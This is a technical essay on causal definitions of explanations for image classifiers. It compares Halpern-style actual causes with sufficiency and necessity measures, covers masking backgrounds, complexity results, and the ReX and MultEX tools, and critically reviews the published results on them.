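| Votes | Cause may include other votes (Halpern) | A subset must be a but-for cause | A subset must be a cause, with other votes held at any values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of winning after the intervention is 1 in every row. The 0.25 arises because A votes in four contexts and casts the only vote in one of them. In this election, the first two differences cancel. The disagreement that Chockler and Halpern describe appears only when Mothilal and colleagues limit themselves to but-for causes, as they do when relating α to counterfactual explanations.

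Chockler and Halpern find it unintuitive to deny that A's vote explains the victory. That seems right if the question is what was enough to win. But the 0.25 is also informative, because it measures how often the result would have changed if A alone had abstained. A vote can have Halpern's value of 1 whether it was decisive or never needed.

Some measures fall between the two. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes an older measure called the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) if k other facts must change before the outcome depends on the fact in question. A's vote has responsibility 1 when nobody else votes, 1/2 when one other person votes and 1/3 when both do. Its average responsibility over the four contexts where A votes is about 0.58. The framework's own score also averages over different choices of the facts to hold fixed, whereas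 the actual-cause test requires only that a suitable choice exist.

### Several good explanations of one picture

Chockler and Halpern give a similar example with a picture of a cat. The ears and nose might be enough for the label "cat", and so might the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Halpern's definition can accept each of these as a separate explanation. Chockler and Halpern claim that, for Mothilal and colleagues, only the conjunction of all three is an explanation.

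The claim is not quite right. Suppose we can cover any of the six parts, and the classifier returns "cat" exactly when at least one of the three pairs is fully visible. Let K contain all 64 ways of covering the parts. Under Halpern's definition, the three pairs are the only explanations. The but-for version does reject the ears and nose alone, since covering them has no effect if another pair is visible. But the ears, nose, tail and front paws together are enough for that version. They guarantee the label. Whenever they are visible, covering the ears, tail and front paws leaves no complete pair, so some subset of those three is a cause. All six parts together are therefore not minimal, so they are not an explanation.

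There are twelve such explanations, each with one complete pair and one part from each of the other pairs. The conjunction would be the only explanation if each pair were a single variable that we could only cover or uncover as a whole. The main objection still holds, because the but-for version requires an explanation to include parts of the cat that have nothing to do with why the ears and nose are enough.

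It is less clear how often a real picture has several explanations. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. They hid the other patches by blurring them or setting them to zero. Their broadest search found an average of 1.87 sets per photograph with no patches in common, or 4.51 if two sets could share one patch.

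Chockler and Halpern cite this work for the claim that images usually have more than one explanation. But Shitole and colleagues report that the same search found exactly one set for 79% of photographs when no overlap was allowed, and for 59% when one shared patch was allowed. The 79% conflicts with another of their figures, in which two is the most common number of non-overlapping sets. Their results show that many photographs have several explanations, but not that most do.

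Chockler and Halpern also say that the sets found by existing tools match Halpern's definition if K contains the original image and all its partial coverings. This holds only if uncovering more of the picture never changes the label. Kelly and Chockler show a ladybug photograph in which one small set of pixels is enough for "ladybug" when everything else is covered, but uncovering at most 20 more pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt. The small set therefore fails EX1(b) for that K.

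### Estimating the two probabilities

Computing α and β exactly requires running the classifier on every context, so Mothilal and colleagues estimated them with programs that search for counterfactual examples, which are altered inputs with a different prediction. They scored a feature's necessity by letting a program change only that feature and recording how often it found a counterfactual. They scored sufficiency by fixing the feature, letting the program change everything else, and measuring how far the success rate fell.

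They tested the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, using 200 inputs from each of three datasets. On the German credit data, no single top feature had a necessity score above 50%, and many were below 30%. Sufficiency scores were close to 0 on two datasets. On the third, a loan dataset, when the program searched for diverse examples, the score was below 20% even for the dominant feature, a loan grade assigned by the lender.

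The sufficiency score is closer to a test of EX1(b), which a single exception is enough to fail, than to an estimate of the probability that β limits. That probability is an average over contexts, whereas a search program looks for exceptions. If fixing a feature preserves the prediction in 90% of contexts, a good search program could still find a counterfactual among the other 10% every time, and the score would be 0. The low scores therefore show that the top features do not guarantee the predictions, but the features could still preserve them in most contexts. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) still uses this scoring system and describes both α and β as conditional probabilities, although the formula for β contains an intervention.

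### When the stricter conditions are enough

Although the two versions differ, satisfying the but-for requirement is one way to satisfy Halpern's. Chockler and Halpern prove this as Theorem 2. Assume that the pixels are causally independent and that K contains every image. For α and β above 0, X = x is a partial explanation of the label o with goodness (α, β) if:

- pasting the pixels X = x into an image from K gives the label o with probability at least β;
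- no strict subset of X reaches β;
- among the images that contain these pixels and have the label o, the probability that some change to pixels in X alone would alter the label is at least α.

The first two conditions give the sufficiency and minimality that Halpern requires. Because β is above 0, pasting the pixels into at least one image gives the label o. The pasted image is in K, so the explanation and the label occur together in some context. For α, if changing pixels in X can alter an image's label, then a minimal subset of X that can do so is an actual cause, because the pixels are independent. X therefore contains part of a cause.

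The converse is false. In the election, the theorem gives A's vote goodness (0.25, 1), but under Halpern's definition it has goodness (1, 1).

The difference also affects Chockler and Halpern's argument that K must contain all images. They consider photographs in which a whole cat is clearly visible and its head is small. Changing the head never alters the label because the body is enough to determine it, so they conclude that α = 0 for the head. This is correct under the third condition of Theorem 2, which considers changes to the head alone. Halpern's definition also allows changes to the head to be combined with changes to the body. If the head would also be enough without the body, some of its pixels are part of a larger cause, and α can be as high as 1. The but-for condition therefore requires adding images where only the head is visible, but Halpern's definition does not always require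 them.

### Why Theorem 1 does not extend to partial explanations

For full sufficiency with all images in K, Theorem 1 ensures that a minimal sufficient set contains part of a cause. But Chockler and Halpern show that a minimal set with β = 0.9 may almost never contain part of a cause.

Their example has 2n + 1 pixels, each 0 or 1. With n = 5, there is a first pixel and ten others. The classifier outputs 0 if the number of 0s among the ten is even, and 1 if it is odd. The one exception is the image of eleven 1s, for which the classifier outputs 1 although zero is even.

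Suppose the number of 0s among the ten pixels is even with probability 0.9, and that all patterns with an even number are equally likely, as are all patterns with an odd number. The first pixel is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. Is "the first pixel is 0" a good partial explanation of the output 0?

Setting the first pixel to 0 removes the exception, so the output is 0 whenever the number of 0s among the ten is even, which has probability 0.9. Without the intervention, the probability of output 0 is about 0.8991, because the image of eleven 1s has the wrong output for its parity. The set containing only the first pixel therefore reaches β = 0.9, and it is minimal because the empty set does not.

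When the first pixel and the output are both 0, the other ten pixels have 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. If at least one of the ten is 0, changing the first pixel has no effect, while changing any one of the ten makes the number of 0s odd and changes the output. Each of the ten is therefore an actual cause by itself. A larger cause containing the first pixel would also have to contain one of the ten, which would violate AC3. The first pixel is a cause only when all ten others are 1, which has probability 1/512. So α can be at most about 0.002, even though β is 0.9.

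The ten pixels that do matter have much lower values for β. Setting one of them to its value in the image changes it in about half of the images we draw, and each change reverses the parity. The output is then 0 with probability about 0.5, although about 90% of the images that already have that pixel value have output 0. Setting nine of the ten still gives only about 0.5, since the parity still depends on the tenth.

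Chockler and Halpern explain that Theorem 1 has no obvious counterpart here because different contexts can satisfy the two parts of EX1. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the nearest image with a different label differing from the original somewhere in X, which is certain only if X guarantees the label. But when β is below 1, that image may be one of the permitted exceptions. In the parity example, the nearest images with output 1 usually have one of the ten pixels changed and the first pixel still at 0, so they belong to the 10% of cases where setting the first pixel to 0 does not give the output 0.

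Chockler and Halpern admit that the example is somewhat contrived. It depends on a threshold between 0.8991 and 0.9, so the first pixel qualifies by raising the probability of the output by less than 0.001. If we also required an intervention to raise that probability by at least 0.01, we could rule out the first pixel without searching for causes. Halpern's definition has no such requirement, so anyone who accepts a β below 1 has to check α separately.

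## Pixel sets that suffice against one masked background

Halpern's definition needs a set of contexts, and a partial explanation also needs a probability for each one. A simpler test uses a single context: cover the whole picture, uncover some pixels, and see whether the original label comes back. Chockler and colleagues define explanations this way in the mask encoding, where the context u₀ covers every pixel and O is 1 if the label matches that of the original image x. A set of pixels V is a single-context explanation of the label if two conditions hold:

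- EXIM1. (M, u₀) ⊨ [V ← 1](O = 1). Uncovering V in the fully covered picture gives the original label.
- EXIM2. V is minimal, meaning that no strict subset of V satisfies EXIM1.

This differs from Halpern's definition with K = {u₀}. EX3 requires the explanation to be true in some context in K, but u₀ masks every pixel, so only the empty set could meet that condition.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a set that satisfies EXIM1 a baseline sufficient reason and warn that its value depends heavily on the chosen baseline. They note that text sometimes offers a natural baseline, because some language models are trained with a special token that stands for a missing word. Most image classifiers have no such baseline.

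Many tools use 0 as the masking value, but 0 is not always black. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) point out in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that their tool inserts the 0 after preprocessing the image. Preprocessing usually subtracts the average colour of the training images, in which case 0 represents that average, a dull grey.

The three-pixel classifier shows how much the background matters. With a black mask, uncovering A gives the image 100, which has output 1. No set without A gives output 1, so A alone is the only explanation of 111. With a white mask, the covered picture is 111 itself. It already has output 1, so the explanation is the empty set. Kelly and Chockler's masking function can also fill the covered pixels from any other image, which gives eight possible backgrounds:

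| Background | Output with everything covered | Explanation of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | A |
| 001 | 0 | A and B |
| 010 | 0 | A and C |
| 011 | 0 | A |
| 100 | 1 | the empty set |
| 101 | 0 | B |
| 110 | 0 | C |
| 111 | 1 | the empty set |

Any pixel can be the whole explanation or no part of it, depending on the background. A pixel whose value matches the background can never belong to an explanation, because uncovering it changes nothing. A black mask therefore excludes the pure black pixels in a ladybug's spots, however much the classifier relies on them.

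### The link to actual causes

Chockler and colleagues proved that a single-context explanation is an actual cause under one assumption, which is that the fully covered picture has a different label from x. V is then a single-context explanation exactly when V = 0 is an actual cause of O = 0 in u₀. In other words, covering the pixels in V is what cost the picture its label. The proof compares the conditions one by one:

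- AC1 holds because u₀ sets every bit to 0, and the assumption makes O equal to 0.
- AC2 amounts to EXIM1. A bit has only two values, so the only way to change it is to uncover the pixel. The bits are causally independent, so holding others fixed makes no difference.
- AC3 amounts to EXIM2. It also rules out sets in which only some of the bits need to change.

The cause in this lemma is a cause of the classifier's output on the masked image, not on the original. At the black image 000, A = 0 is the only actual cause of the output 0. This matches the explanation for the black mask, even though all three pixels are actual causes at 111.

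If the covered picture has the same label as x, the equivalence fails. O = 0 is then false in u₀ and has no causes, but the definition still returns the empty set. This is bound to happen for some pictures, because a classifier returns a label even for a blank image. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, observed that every model they tested assigned a class to plain coloured images. So for any fixed masking colour, there is one class whose pictures all have the empty set as their explanation. This matters little when there are a thousand classes, but a two-class classifier has no useful explanations for one of its classes.

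### When more of the picture undoes the decision

With a black mask, uncovering A gives the input 100 and the output 1. Uncovering B as well gives 110 and the output 0, and uncovering C too restores the output 1. The same thing happens with a real network in Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example. The sufficient set is labeled "ladybug", adding a few more pixels changes the label to "eft", and the full photograph is labeled "ladybug" again. (Their paper gives the number of extra pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.)

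A classifier is monotonic, for a given image and masking value, if, once a set of uncovered pixels produces the original label, uncovering more pixels never changes it. To check whether V is minimal for such a classifier, it is enough to remove each pixel of V on its own and test whether the remaining pixels are still sufficient. This works because if some strict subset of V is sufficient, then so is every set between that subset and V, including one that lacks only a single pixel of V.

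This shortcut fails for the three-pixel classifier. Covering any one pixel of the full image 111 with black gives 011, 101 or 110, all with output 0. Someone deleting pixels one at a time would therefore stop at once and report that all three are needed, although A alone is enough. More generally, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) state in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for a single input, deleting features one at a time does not always lead to a minimal set.

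They also found a setting where the method does work. They score a set of pixel positions by drawing a random picture and a second that agrees with it at those positions, then recording how often the two have the same label. This score never falls when the set grows. For the three-pixel classifier with eight equally likely images, it is 0.625 for no pixels, 0.75 for A, still 0.75 for A and B, and 1 for all three. But the score averages over all pictures, so it measures which positions are informative in general and cannot identify the pixels that led the classifier to label a particular photograph "ladybug".

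### Necessary and complete sets

The opposite test starts with the original picture, the context u₁, and covers some of it. Kelly and Chockler call V a necessary explanation if it is a minimal set that satisfies the following condition:

- EXN1. (M, u₁) ⊨ [V ← 0](O = 0). Covering V in the original picture changes the label.

By the reasoning in the lemma above, a necessary explanation is an actual cause of O = 1 in u₁. With a black mask, A, B and C are each a necessary explanation of the output for 111. With a white mask there is none, because covering a white pixel with white has no effect. Kelly and Chockler write that necessary explanations always exist, since the whole image is one if no smaller set is. This is true only if covering some or all of the pixels changes the label.

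A complete explanation satisfies both EXIM1 and EXN1, and no strict subset of it satisfies both. With a black mask, A alone is the complete explanation for 111, because 100 has output 1 and 011 has output 0. But the output changes if B is uncovered along with A. Despite the name "complete", checking that a set is both sufficient and necessary takes only two test pictures, one showing just the set and one showing everything else, so the check doesn't cover pictures that show the set with only some of the other pixels.

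For a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set shares a pixel with every necessary set. If the two had no pixel in common, covering only the necessary set would leave the sufficient set fully visible. The label would then have to change because the necessary set is covered, but a monotonic classifier would have to keep it because the sufficient set is visible, which is a contradiction. In the three-pixel classifier, which is not monotonic, {A} is sufficient and {B} is necessary, and they do not overlap.

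This helps to explain why Kelly and colleagues report that complete sets tend to be larger than sufficient ones. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a starfish with four separate sufficient sets. A monotonic classifier would keep the label as long as any one of them remained visible, so a necessary set would have to include pixels from all four.

Covering a complete set also shows how the classifier labels the rest of the picture. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network ResNet50 labels a monkey "colobus". When the complete set, which includes the muzzle, is covered, the label changes to "guenon", another kind of monkey. ResNet50 therefore needed those pixels to distinguish a colobus from a guenon, but it still labelled the picture as a monkey without them. In another example, the network MobileNet wrongly labels a picture "ox", and covering the complete set changes the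 label to "moped". This result is harder to interpret, and Kelly and Chockler suggest that the original mistake may be responsible.

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, also argue that sufficiency or necessity alone can miss important features. Kelly and colleagues provide some practical evidence for combining them in medical imaging, where they altered healthy scans using pixel values from scans labelled "tumor". They compared values from sufficient sets with values from complete sets, along with several other methods. When only small alterations were allowed, the complete sets worked best, changing the label for 85% of 560 brain scans and 67% of 277 skin images within chosen limits on visual difference. However, a larger set also supplies more pixel values, so the advantage may come from size rather than necessity.

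### Confidence

EXIM1 requires the right label but sets no minimum confidence. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network labels a picture "washbasin" with confidence 0.6. The sufficient set gets the same label, but with confidence 0.04. The complete set gets it with confidence 0.757, higher than the whole picture, so some of the pixels outside it must lower the network's confidence.

A classifier can assign a label with a confidence of 0.04 if every other class scores lower. Chanchal and colleagues found that plain coloured images produce nearly equal scores for all classes, so a few inserted pixels can easily change which class scores highest. A small sufficient set may therefore show only that a few pixels can break a near-tie, which is a weaker finding than showing which pixels produced the label in the photograph.

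Kelly and Chockler address this with a threshold. A sufficient set is δ-confident if the classifier returns the original label for it with confidence at least δ times its confidence for the whole picture. For the washbasin with δ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.3, so the sufficient set fails and the complete set passes. A complete set has to meet the threshold both when only the set is visible and when the set is covered, but their algorithm checks only the first case.

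The search by Shitole and colleagues required at least 90% of the original confidence but did not require the original label to come first. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake object that a user can set such a threshold as low as they like, until any combination of patches counts as sufficient. The objection has less force at 90%. If the original confidence is above 0.56, then 90% of it is more than 0.5, and no other label can score higher. But the "ox" picture had a confidence of only 0.29, so another label could come first. Kelly and Chockler avoid this problem by requiring both the original label and a minimum confidence.

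Nobody has a principled value for δ. Kelly and colleagues leave open how low the confidence can go before a pixel set stops being informative about the model, and Chanchal and colleagues repeat their experiments at six thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

Kelly and Chockler also look for sets that reproduce the original confidence exactly. They start from a complete set and add what they call adjustment pixels, one at a time, until the confidence matches that of the whole picture to four decimal places. If the complete set gives too high a confidence, as with the washbasin, they begin with the pixels that seem to matter least for the label. If it gives too low a confidence, they begin with those that seem to matter most. A lower δ gives smaller complete sets but requires more adjustment pixels.

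They ran this procedure on three networks and three collections of photographs, ranking the pixels with three tools. These included ReX, which estimates each pixel's causal influence by covering parts of the image, and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal values.

| Ranking tool | Sufficient set, average share of the image | Set that matches the original confidence, average share |
|---|---|---|
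| ReX | about 4% | about 53% |
| LIME | about 14% | about 54% |
| Grad-CAM | varies greatly between networks | about 59% |

The choice of tool strongly affects the sufficient sets but has very little effect on the sets that match the confidence. Some of the 53% may reflect the stopping rule, which requires a match to four decimal places. A single added pixel can push the confidence past the target without matching it, and the search then has to continue. The 53% therefore does not establish that half of a typical photograph matters to the classifier.

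### How hard it is to check an explanation

Checking EXIM1 takes one run of the classifier. EXIM2 is harder to check because a set of 20 pixels already has more than a million strict subsets, and 4% of a small photograph is about 2,000 pixels. If the classifier were monotonic, one run per pixel would be enough. Chockler and colleagues proved that, without this assumption, deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete.

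A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any co-NP-complete problem. The theorem treats the classifier as a formula that is quick to evaluate, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of subsets.

Deciding whether V is an explanation is in co-NP. If V is not an explanation, either V fails EXIM1 or some strict subset of V satisfies it. The first case can be checked with one run of the classifier on V. In the second, the subset serves as evidence and can be checked with one run on that subset.

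To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, Chockler and colleagues start from a known co-NP-complete problem: deciding whether a logical formula φ, with variables X₁ to Xₙ, is false for every assignment of 0s and 1s. They treat each variable as a mask bit, so each assignment describes a partial covering of an image with n pixels. They then let O be 1 if exactly one of two things is true: φ holds, or all the variables are 1. The formula φ is false for every assignment exactly when the set of all n pixels is a single-context explanation:

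- If φ is always false, O is 1 only when every pixel is visible. The full set then satisfies EXIM1 and no smaller set does.
- If the full set is an explanation, O is 1 when every pixel is visible, so φ is false for that assignment. No smaller set makes O equal to 1, so φ is false for all the other assignments too.

A fast method for checking explanations would therefore also solve the problem about formulas. For example, let φ be "X₁ is 1 and X₂ is 0". Then O is 1 whenever X₁ is 1, so the first pixel alone is enough. The set of both pixels is therefore not minimal, which correctly indicates that φ can be true.

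The published construction has a small gap. If φ is true when all the variables are 1, then O is 0 for the uncovered picture, which is impossible because an uncovered picture always has its own label. Evaluating φ for that assignment first fixes this. If φ is true there, the question about φ is settled, and the construction can output any fixed example of a set that is not an explanation. Otherwise, the construction works as it is.

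For general causal models, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* places checking an actual cause in a harder class, DP, which combines an NP problem with a co-NP problem. The NP part comes from AC2, which involves a search for new values and for facts to hold fixed. Independent mask bits make this search unnecessary, so only the minimality condition remains hard. Kelly and Chockler proved that checking necessary explanations is also co-NP-complete. Their proof flips every bit and the output, which turns uncovering pixels in u₀ into covering them in u₁.

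A set containing one pixel is minimal only if the empty set does not also satisfy EXIM1. Chockler and colleagues write that EXIM2 holds automatically for such a set because it has no strict subsets, but the empty set is one. With a white mask, for example, A satisfies EXIM1 for the image 111 but is not minimal, because the empty set satisfies it too. Checking a single pixel therefore takes only two runs, one with the pixel visible and one with everything covered.

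A minimal set can be much larger than the smallest sufficient set, so finding the smallest is a different problem. Bassan and colleagues proved in 2025 that this problem is NP-complete for a single baseline and networks with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. If the image has n pixels and the smallest set has at least one, returning the whole image gives a set at most n times as large as the smallest. Bassan and colleagues showed that guaranteeing a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε above 0, is NP-hard, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result unless P = NP. In 2026, Bassan and colleagues similarly ruled out any bounded approximation for a single input, even with only one reference image. These worst-case results leave open how well a heuristic search performs on ordinary photographs.

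## How small pixel sets are found, and how small they are

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels and 2^50,176 subsets of them, so no search can try them all. ReX, the tool that Chockler and colleagues built to approximate single-context explanations, ranks the pixels by testing large rectangles first and dividing only those that matter. It then uncovers pixels in rank order until the classifier gives the original label again.

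### Ranking the pixels

The ranking estimates what Chockler and colleagues call sufficient responsibility. A pixel's score is 1/m, where m is the size of the smallest single-context explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. With a black mask, the only explanation of 111 in the three-pixel classifier is A, so A scores 1 and the other two score 0. With the background 001, the explanation is A and B, and each scores 1/2. In the covered picture, a pixel restores the label only together with m − 1 others, so its score is the degree of responsibility 1/(k + 1) from the election example, with k = m − 1.

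Computing these scores exactly is intractable, so ReX scores regions instead:

1. Split the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles, with the rest covered. There are 15 combinations with at least one rectangle visible, and one of them is the original picture, which leaves 14 to run.
3. Score each rectangle with the formula above, counting rectangles instead of pixels. A rectangle that restores the label alone scores 1. If the label takes two rectangles together, each scores 1/2.
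4. Split the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If two rectangles work only together, keep one visible while splitting the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same score.

The published pseudocode for step 3 does not match the definition. To score a rectangle, it searches the pictures that keep the label but lose it once that rectangle is covered too, takes the one with the fewest covered rectangles, k, and returns 1/(k + 1). If the label depends on a single rectangle, covering it in the original picture changes the label, so k = 0 and the score is 1. But if the label depends on two rectangles together, covering either one also changes the label, so both score 1. The worked example in the same paper gives them 0.5 each, as the definition requires.

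ReX divides each rectangle's score equally among its pixels, repeats the whole procedure from 20 random starting splits, and averages the results. The repetition matters because the method assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say that this can fail in principle but that they do not see it fail in practice. It does fail for the three-pixel classifier. Here are the scores for 111 with a black mask if we split the pixels into two parts instead of four:

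| Split | What restores the output 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} and {B, C} | the first part alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} and {C} | both parts together | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A, C} and {B} | both parts together | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second split, C outranks A, although C's exact responsibility is 0. The part {A, B} fails on its own because uncovering B cancels the effect of A. Averaging ranks A first, and uncovering A is then enough.

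The same improvement appears with a real network and a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The map of scores is crude after one starting split. With more starting splits, it develops a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 the main peak is at the rear tyre.

Tests of a related tool, B-ReX, give some idea of how accurate such rankings are. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* applies the split-and-refine method to logical formulas with 3 to 10 variables, which are small enough to compute the exact responsibilities. It measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of scores match. For random ten-variable formulas that could include NOT and exclusive OR, B-ReX had an average error of 0.072, compared with 0.105 for the next best tool and 0.269 for Shapley values, the credit-sharing rule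 behind SHAP. A stricter test checked whether the top-ranked variables were exactly the relevant ones. B-ReX passed 66% of the time on ten-variable formulas with AND and OR, but only 38% on formulas with exclusive OR. The three-pixel classifier's condition that B equals C is an exclusive OR with its output reversed, so the ranking is least reliable on this kind of classifier.

### Adding pixels until the label returns

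In the second stage, ReX starts from a fully covered picture and uncovers pixels from the highest-ranked down, ten at a time by default, until the classifier returns the original label. The resulting set is sufficient even if the ranking is poor, because the classifier returned that label with only those pixels uncovered.

The pixel set that ReX finds may not be minimal, even if every responsibility score is exact. Suppose a classifier returns the label whenever pixels 1 and 2 are both visible or pixels 3 and 4 are both visible. All four pixels have responsibility 1/2, so the ranking may list them in any order. If the order is 1, 3, 2, 4, ReX recovers the label after adding three pixels. Pixel 3 is then superfluous, but ReX does not go back to remove it.

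Deleting pixels one at a time can stop too early, as it did for the three-pixel classifier. *What made you do this?* (2018) describes a method that avoids this. It covers the whole picture, keeping the confidence as high as it can at each step, and then builds a set by uncovering pixels in reverse order. For one handwritten 9, the confidence falls below the required 0.7 partway through and later recovers.

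Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX runs the classifier O(2^s nN) times, where s is the number of parts in a split, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting splits. Each split takes at most 2^s runs, dividing a picture down to single pixels takes at most about n splits, and ReX repeats the procedure for each of the N starting splits. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and the default settings, 2^s nN is about 16 million.

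In practice the number of runs is far lower. If one of four equal rectangles restored the label at every level, the rectangles would shrink below ten pixels after seven splits, and 20 starting splits would take about 2,000 runs. The bound also assumes that the search divides each region only once, but the pseudocode refines every successful combination of rectangles. Because combinations overlap, it could divide the same region many times. The default settings largely avoid this by refining only the smallest successful combination.

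### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX against eight other tools on three networks. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Large are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole picture. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them together. The photographs came from four collections:

- a small version of the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes;
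- VOC2012 and ECSSD, which include outlines of the objects drawn by people;
- "Photobombing", which consists of ImageNet photographs with an added patch that hides part of the picture without changing the label.

The other tools rank pixels but do not select a sufficient set, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's second stage to every ranking. These are the average set sizes on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image:

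| Tool | What it uses | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | outputs | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | internal layers | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | outputs | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | outputs | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| NoiseTunnel | gradients | 18.5 | 11.2 | 39.0 |
| LRP | internal layers | 27.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GradientSHAP | gradients | 28.6 | 13.9 | 38.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 40.6 | 34.1 | 47.1 |
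| KernelSHAP | outputs | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |

(A gradient describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels.)

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 3.3% is about 1,670 pixels, or a square 41 pixels wide. ReX found the smallest sets on average for every network and collection. Its paper gives the average as 3% to 5% of the image, which is right for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but the averages for ViT range from 14% to 22%. The paper also calls the sets very close to minimal on real images, but the comparison shows only that they are smaller than those from other rankings, because nobody knows how large the minimal sets inside them are.

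Set size is also the measure most favourable to ReX, which ranks pixels by whether they restore the label on a covered picture. The other tools have different aims, and all ran with default settings.

ReX does well on insertion curves for a similar reason. To draw one, we uncover the pixels in rank order and plot the network's confidence in the original label. A larger area under the curve means the confidence rises sooner. ReX had the largest area in all four collections for ResNet50 and in three of the four for ConvNeXt. For ViT, LIME had a larger area than ReX in all four.

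The outlines drawn by people can be used to test the tools without covering pixels. On VOC2012, between 55% and 64% of the pixels in ReX's sets lay inside the outlines, depending on the network, compared with 26% to 36% for the best of the other tools. On ECSSD, however, at least one other tool did better than ReX for each network, with the largest gap for ConvNeXt (68% to 57%). An accurate tool can also score low if the network relies on the background.

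On Photobombing, about 96% to 97% of the pixels in ReX's sets lay outside the added patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. If the patch is small, most randomly chosen pixels would also lie outside it, so the gap between the tools is more informative than the high percentages.

ReX took about six seconds per picture in total. Grad-CAM computes its ranking almost instantly, but extracting a pixel set from that ranking brought the total to about four seconds.

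### The argument about deletion curves

A deletion curve plots the classifier's confidence as pixels in the original picture are covered, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking is usually expected to make the confidence fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. ReX does badly by this measure. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, its area was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for GradientSHAP, although GradientSHAP's sufficient sets are more than eight times as large.

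Chockler and colleagues argue that a small deletion area is not a sign of a good explanation, because a picture with several sufficient sets can keep its label until all of them have lost some pixels. They compare the starfish photograph, which has four such sets and a deletion area of 0.32, with a bison photograph, which has one region of interest and an area of 0.10. They attribute the difference to the pictures, and argue that a ranking that found only one of the starfish sets would do better by damaging the others more or less at random.

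This is a good reason not to compare deletion areas between pictures, but a weaker reason to ignore them when comparing tools on the same picture. In the earlier four-pixel classifier, pixels 1 and 2 are enough for the label, and so are 3 and 4. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 restores the label after two insertions but takes three deletions to remove it. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 takes three insertions and only two deletions. No order is best at both, because insertion restores the label once any one sufficient set is complete, while deletion removes it only once every sufficient set is broken. Deletion curves therefore provide some information about necessary sets, which ReX's ranking is not designed to find.

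### Several sets in one picture

A picture can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, derive the maximum from a theorem by Sperner. No minimal set can contain another, so a picture with n pixels has at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) of them, which is the number of ways to choose half of the pixels. A classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green picture. Every choice of half the pixels is then a minimal set, so a ten-pixel picture has 252 of them.

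Most of these sets are nearly identical, so it is more useful to count the sets in a picture that overlap little or not at all. MultEX, which Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built to find such sets, starts from ReX's map of scores. It places a circle at random and gives the network only the pixels inside. If the network does not output the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle a few times and then moves it towards pixels with higher scores. Once the network outputs that label, ReX's second stage selects a smaller set from inside the circle.

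After several such searches, MultEX keeps the largest collection of sets whose overlap is below a chosen limit. It measures overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. The coefficient is 0 for sets with no pixels in common and 1 for identical sets. MultEX is now part of ReX, whose *Multiple Explanations* page gives the example of a peacock with four sets that do not overlap.

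Chockler and colleagues counted non-overlapping sets in about 3,900 ImageNet photographs, first requiring only the original label and then also at least 90% of the original confidence. Their counts give these shares of photographs with two or more sets:

| Network | Label only | Label and 90% of the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 48% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 13% |
| ViT | 31% | 5% |

Whether most photographs have several explanations depends on the network and on how much confidence we require. For ConvNeXt, the most common number of explanations per photograph falls from five to one when we add a confidence requirement. Chockler and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt needs few pixels to assign a label but many to assign it with confidence. These counts could be too low because the search looks only inside circles and stops after a limited number of attempts.

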